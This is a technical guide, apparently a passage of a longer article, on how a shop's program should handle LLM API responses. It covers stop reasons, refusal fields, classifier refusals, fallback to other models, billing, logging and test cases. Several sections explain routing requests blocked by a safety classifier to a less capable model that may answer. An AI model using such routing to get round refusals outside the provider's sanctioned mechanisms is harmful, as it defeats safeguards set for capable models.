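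stop reason is not on the "normal" list       -> unknown
refusal field contains text                   -> declined
text is empty or doesn't match the schema     -> invalid
status is not "complete"                      -> partial or declined
detector flags the text or gives no verdict   -> review
none of these                                 -> accept
```

For OpenAI's Responses API, "stop reason" here means the `status` and the reason in `incomplete_details`. The shop's original loop has no schema or status field, so after checking the refusal field it only has to reject empty text and run the detector.

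### Why the checks come in this order

The handler checks for HTTP errors first because an error response contains no reply to examine. It then checks for a blocked prompt, which leaves no stop reason to read. Software that connects Gemini to Drupal, a system for building websites, lacked this second check. As stijnstroobants reported in *ValueError*, the code tried to read the reply's text before checking that there was a candidate, and crashed.

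The handler checks the stop reason first because it shows whether the reply is complete, and an empty `refusal` field means little if the reply broke off early. This order adds a small cost when one of OpenAI's models reaches the token limit while writing a refusal, because the handler treats the refusal as truncation and the shop pays for a pointless retry.

The handler checks the refusal field before the schema because a parser would report a refusal as broken JSON. It then has to parse the JSON before it can read the status. The text detector costs money and makes mistakes, so it should run only on replies that have passed every other check.

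The handler also has to stop processing a response when a check fails. OpenAI's Python sample for JSON mode prints a refusal and then carries on. The finish reason after a refusal can be `stop`, in which case the last branch prints the content as if it were the JSON. If a comment in the sample is right, that content is the model's explanation for refusing. The Go version of the sample returns as soon as it finds a refusal.

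### Stop reasons the handler doesn't know

The handler should accept only the stop reasons on a short list. For the shop's loop, the list has one entry, `end_turn`. The last lines of Anthropic's `handle_response`, the sample function described earlier, work the other way round:

```
Anthropic's sample:
    case _:            return the first text block, or ""

The shop's handler:
    case "end_turn":   continue with the next check
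    case _:            return unknown
```

According to Anthropic's *API versions*, the company may add values to lists of this kind without releasing a new version of the API. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that on August 7, 2026, Managed Agents gained the stop reason `budget_reached` for a session that has spent all the money allowed for it. Code with a permissive default would treat that session as finished. Client libraries also have to be updated to include new values. For example, Hackage's *Changelog for claude-1.2.0* shows that a Haskell library added `model_context_window_exceeded` in that version.

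Anthropic has also added a fifth refusal category, `general_harms`, to the four it documented in June 2026. A handler should treat an unfamiliar category like a null one, as a refusal without further detail.

If Anthropic introduced a harmless new value for ordinary completions, the strict list would make the shop reject thousands of good descriptions. The program should therefore save the whole response and alert the developer. If the value proves harmless, the developer can add it to the list and run the saved responses through the handler again without paying for new ones.

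### What to do after each failure

| Outcome | First step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit, overload or server fault | Wait, then resend the same request | Try the product again in a later run |
| Other error in the 400s | Fix the request or the account | Ask the provider |
| Blocked prompt | Rephrase it | Human review |
| Truncated reply | Raise the limit and retry once, or continue if the text is long prose | Leave the description empty |
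| Classifier refusal | Send the request to a fallback model | Human review |
| Refusal for `reasoning_extraction` | Stop the run and change the prompt | Contact Anthropic with the request ID |
| OpenAI's `refusal` field, or the status `declined` | Human review, or ask the supplier if data is missing | Drop the item |
| Empty or invalid text | Retry once | Human review |
| Status `partial`, or text flagged by the detector | Human review | Drop the item |
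| Unknown stop reason | Save the response and alert the developer | Keep the item back |

Dropping an item means publishing the product without a description or leaving it off the website. That may be fine for a phone case that is about to be discontinued, but an employee should write the description of an insecticide.

An empty reply needs different treatment in a conversation. If the shop's chat assistant gets one from Claude with the stop reason `end_turn`, sending the same history back won't help, because the model has already ended its turn. Anthropic's suggested last resort is to add a new user message with the text "Please continue".

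Retrying is not among the table's recommendations for a refusal that the model wrote itself. A second attempt might produce a proper description, but if a program keeps retrying until the detector accepts an output, each attempt is another chance for the detector to miss a refusal. If the model always refuses to describe a particular knife and the detector misses 5% of refusals, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is about 40%.

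### Three ways to set up a fallback

A fallback can work where a plain retry fails because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capabilities. A less capable model may be allowed to answer a security question that a stronger one has to decline. Only a classifier refusal triggers the fallback. Rate limit errors, server errors and refusals that Claude writes as ordinary text reach the program unchanged.

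Claude's own apps switch models automatically. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the apps currently send blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. API customers have to turn fallback on, which they can do in three ways.

**Server-side fallback** runs within one request. The developer sets the `fallbacks` parameter to `default` or a list of up to three models. With `default`, Anthropic picks a model based on the refusal category, and the refusal stands if Anthropic recommends none for that category. A list can include only models Anthropic permits, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 the only one is Claude Sonnet 5.

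The feature is in beta on the Claude API and on the Google Cloud service that Anthropic manages. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, with a model to try directly in the `recommended_model` field. A busy application could therefore get refusals instead of fallback responses when its traffic is highest.

**Client-side fallback** uses middleware, code in Anthropic's SDK that runs between the program and the API. The developer gives it an ordered list of models once, and it tries the next one after each refusal. If every model refuses, the middleware returns the last refusal as a normal response, so the handler still has to check the stop reason.

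**A manual retry** is code that the developer writes to detect the refusal and resend the request with a different model name.

The shop's loop can't use the server-side form because Claude Haiku 5.5 doesn't support it. Message Batches don't support it either, and a batch item that includes `fallbacks` comes back as an error. The shop can use the middleware for individual requests. For a batch, it can collect the refused items and submit them to another model as a second batch.

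Manually retrying a long conversation on another model also adds a caching cost. A prompt cache stores the processed beginning of a conversation so that the next request costs less, but each model has its own cache. If a conversation of 100,000 tokens moves to Opus 4.8, writing the new cache would cost about 63 cents, compared with 5 cents to read an existing one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit token that removes the difference. The refusal includes this token, and the program sends it back with the retry within five minutes. The system prompt, messages and tools have to match the refused request exactly.

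A difference in the beta headers can also cause a mismatch, though the resulting error message identifies the request body as the cause. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* advises retrying without the token if it causes trouble, which usually loses only the discount. But if tools on Anthropic's servers ran before the refusal, a retry without the token runs them again and charges for them again. None of this applies to the shop's product loop, because Haiku 5.5 refusals carry no credit. The server-side form and the middleware apply any credit automatically.

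### Finding out which model answered

Suppose the shop's chat assistant runs on Sonnet 5.5, with Sonnet 5 as its fallback, and a customer asks about the penetration-testing manual. A classifier declines the request and Sonnet 5 answers. Cut down to the essential fields, and with invented values, the response looks like this:

```
"model": "claude-sonnet-5",
"content": [
  {
    "type": "fallback",
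    "from": { "model": "claude-sonnet-5-5" },
    "to": { "model": "claude-sonnet-5" },
    "trigger": { "type": "refusal", "category": "cyber" }
  },
  { "type": "text", "text": "The manual covers ..." }
],
"stop_reason": "end_turn",
"usage": {
  "output_tokens": 90,
  "iterations": [
    { "type": "message", "model": "claude-sonnet-5-5",
      "output_tokens": 0 },
    { "type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-sonnet-5",
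      "output_tokens": 90 }
  ]
}
```

The stop reason is `end_turn`, so a log of stop reasons alone would show an ordinary answer from Sonnet 5.5. The handler should record both the model it requested and the one in the `model` field. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, does this and also counts the fallbacks in each test. Without this record, a researcher could credit one model with another's answers, and a shop could spend a long time trying to work out why some replies have a different style.

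The `fallback` block marks the point where one model took over from another. The `trigger` was added later and was missing from Anthropic's June 2026 documentation. UK AISI still describes the category as unavailable after a successful fallback, but Anthropic now documents the `trigger`, so a program that reads the raw response should be able to log the category.

The block can also break code that worked before. In the example it comes first, so code that reads text from the first block will fail. A refusal in the middle of a stream is harder to notice. The API keeps the text that Sonnet 5.5 has already written and adds the `fallback` block, and Sonnet 5 continues from there. This splits the answer into two text blocks, so a program that saves only the first, as several of Anthropic's samples do, gets part of the answer with a normal stop reason. The program should join all the text blocks.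 Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial text and the second model starts again.

When a stream switches models partway through, the opening `message_start` event contains the name of the requested model, so the handler has to get the second model's name from the `fallback` block or from `usage.iterations`, which arrives at the end of the stream.

`usage.iterations` lists every attempt. A model that declined has an entry of type `message`, and the model that answered has one of type `fallback_message`. If every model declines, the last one is also listed as a `fallback_message`, so the program should count a successful fallback only if a `fallback_message` entry is present and the stop reason isn't `refusal`.

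### Later turns in the same conversation

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic keeps a record of which model answered. If the customer asks about delivery times next, that request goes straight to Sonnet 5, provided it still includes `fallbacks`. This avoids paying for an attempt that a classifier would probably decline again, because the question about the manual is still in the conversation.

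The second reply has no `fallback` block because no model declined that turn. A program that counts these blocks would find one, although Sonnet 5 wrote two replies. The program can recognize such a turn by a `fallback_message` entry without a `message` entry for Sonnet 5.5, and by the name in the `model` field. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so the program also has to handle the case where Sonnet 5.5 gets the next question.

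When the program sends the conversation back, it should leave the `fallback` block where it was. It should remove any thinking from before the block, along with any calls to the developer's own tools, because the first model may not have finished them.

### Billing by category

Whether Anthropic charges for a refusal depends on when it arrives and on its category. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and for the output already sent. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging on the Claude API for refusals that arrive before any output, but it resumed charging for three categories of them on September 24.

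| Category | Charge for a refusal before any output | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | No | Fallback |
| `bio` | Yes | Fallback |
| `frontier_llm` | Yes | Fallback |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Yes | Change the prompt |
| `general_harms` | No | Fallback |
| None given | No | Fallback |

When a fallback follows a refusal that Anthropic charges for, the customer pays for both attempts, each at its own model's price. The top-level token counts in `usage` cover only the attempt that produced the returned message, so a cost report has to add up the entries in `usage.iterations`. It also has to check the refusal's category, because `usage.iterations` includes the tokens of free refusals. UK AISI warns that Inspect underestimates the cost when a fallback follows a refusal in one of the three charged categories. Even free refusals count against the requested model's rate limit.

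The prompt is usually the cause of a `reasoning_extraction` refusal, so Anthropic tells developers to change it and doesn't recommend a fallback model. If the shop's prompt asked for a "reasoning" field, classifiers might decline all 10,000 requests. A custom retry that sent every refusal to Opus 4.8 would then run the whole catalogue on that model. If Opus 4.8 answered, this would cost about $44, compared with less than a dollar on Haiku 5.5. The handler should stop the run after a few of these refusals in a row.

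A developer who wants to see how Claude reasoned can set the thinking display to "summarized" and read the thinking blocks.

### The shop's 10,000 replies

In an illustrative batch of 10,000 replies, all with HTTP status 200, 9,700 are good descriptions, 120 are truncated, 60 are classifier refusals and 120 are refusals the model wrote itself. The truncated replies and classifier refusals add up to 180 abnormal stop reasons, the same total as in the earlier batch example but with a different split.

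| What the handler checks | Published | Faulty items published | Held for a retry or fallback | Sent to an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP status only | 10,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP status and stop reason | 9,820 | 120 | 180 | 0 |
| HTTP status, stop reason and text | 9,609 | 6 | 180 | 211 |

Checking the stop reason takes a few lines of code, adds no running cost, and removes 180 of the 300 faulty items. At the error rates assumed earlier, the detector catches 114 of the remaining 120, but 97 of the 211 replies it flags are good descriptions.

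The detector can't replace checking the stop reason. If the shop ran only the detector, it would probably publish nearly all 120 truncated descriptions, because a description that stops early doesn't sound like a refusal.

The 180 held items still need descriptions. The shop retries the 120 truncated ones with a higher limit and sends the 60 classifier refusals to Opus 4.8. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, those 60 requests cost about 26 cents, or roughly 30% of the cost of running the entire catalogue through the other model. That amount is trivial, but the choice of fallback model would matter if the shop had 60,000 refusals.

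The new replies have to go through the same handler. Suppose all 180 are good descriptions. The detector would wrongly flag about two of them, and the employee would approve those along with the other 97. The shop would then have 9,880 good descriptions and 114 products for an employee to write or drop. The 6 refusals that the detector missed would be on the website, about one in every 1,600 descriptions the detector accepted in the first run. In practice some fallbacks would fail too, so an employee would have more than 114 products to handle.

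### Tests with simulated responses

The local server suggested earlier for testing gateways also works for testing the handler. After each prepared response, the test should check what the program wrote to a test database, because other code can save a refusal's text even when the handler classifies the refusal correctly.

| Simulated response | What should happen |
|---|---|
| An overload error, then a good description | One retry and one saved description |
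| A 400 error for a malformed request | No retry and no description |
| Google's blocked prompt, with no candidates | No crash and no description |
| `refusal` with empty content and a null category | The request goes to the fallback model |
| `refusal` with two good sentences | The program discards the text |
| `refusal` with the category `reasoning_extraction` | No fallback, and an alert about the prompt |
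| `max_tokens` with text that ends in a full stop | One retry with a higher limit |
| `end_turn` with no text | One retry, and never a blank description |
| OpenAI's `stop` with text in the `refusal` field | The item goes to an employee |
| JSON with an apology as the title and a price of 0 | The detector flags it |
| The status `partial` with fluent text | The item goes to an employee |
| `end_turn` with an ordinary apology | The detector flags it |
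| A detector call that returns nothing | The item goes to an employee |
| An invented stop reason such as `new_value` | The program saves the response and raises an alert |
| A stream that ends without a stop reason | The program discards the text |
| A `fallback` block between two text blocks | One joined description, with both models in the log |
| A `fallback_message` entry with the stop reason `refusal` | A failed fallback, and no description |
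| A later turn without a `fallback` block | The log names the model that answered |

The tests should also include good descriptions that look suspicious, such as the one for the mug with the slogan "I don't do Mondays". If the detector flags it, the program should send it to an employee instead of deleting it.

Refusals are hard to produce in a live test. In September 2025, Anthropic published a string designed to trigger one, but its November 2026 guide no longer includes the string, so a test suite shouldn't depend on it.

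### What to monitor

The most useful check is whether the outcome counts add up to the number of products. Every product should have exactly one current outcome, so after the shop's first run, the 9,609 accepted, 211 in review and 180 held add up to 10,000. If the sum is lower, the program has lost some products without recording why.

The shop should also keep these counts, separated by model and by prompt version:

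- **Classifier refusals by category.** At the rate in the example, a group of 500 products would contain about 3. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about 0.1% of groups, so ten is a reasonable level for an alert, though similar products such as knives may arrive together and set it off.
- **Truncated replies.** A sudden rise after a change of model often means that reasoning is using up the limit.
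- **Unknown or missing stop reasons.** The first one should trigger an alert.
- **Empty and invalid replies, and detector calls without a verdict.**
- **Detector flags, and the share that employees confirm.** In the example, employees confirm 54%. A count of zero flags more likely means a broken detector than a perfect run.
- **Replies by the model that actually answered.**
- **Retries and cost for each published description.**

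Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and one for each reply from a fallback model, with an alert on the gap between the two counts. In the shop's loop, 60 refusals and 54 fallback replies would mean that 6 products still have no description.

In a chat assistant, comparing the number of refusals with the number of fallback replies can hide failures. Suppose 10 conversations each have one refusal and the fallback model answers 6 of them. If each of those 6 customers then asks one more question, the fallback model writes 12 replies. That is more than the number of refusals, although 4 customers never got an answer. Counting the responses whose final stop reason is `refusal` is safer, because no model answered those requests.

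If the shop uses the SDK's fallback middleware, the position of its logging code affects the counts. According to Anthropic, middleware later in the list runs closer to the API in most SDKs. A logger placed after the fallback middleware should therefore record every attempt, including the refusals. A logger placed before it records only the final reply, so a successful fallback looks like a single request.

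Since October 14, 2026, Anthropic has also offered a beta export to OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, so developers can trace API requests in their existing monitoring software. The handler still has to add its own outcomes to those traces, including the refusals the detector finds.
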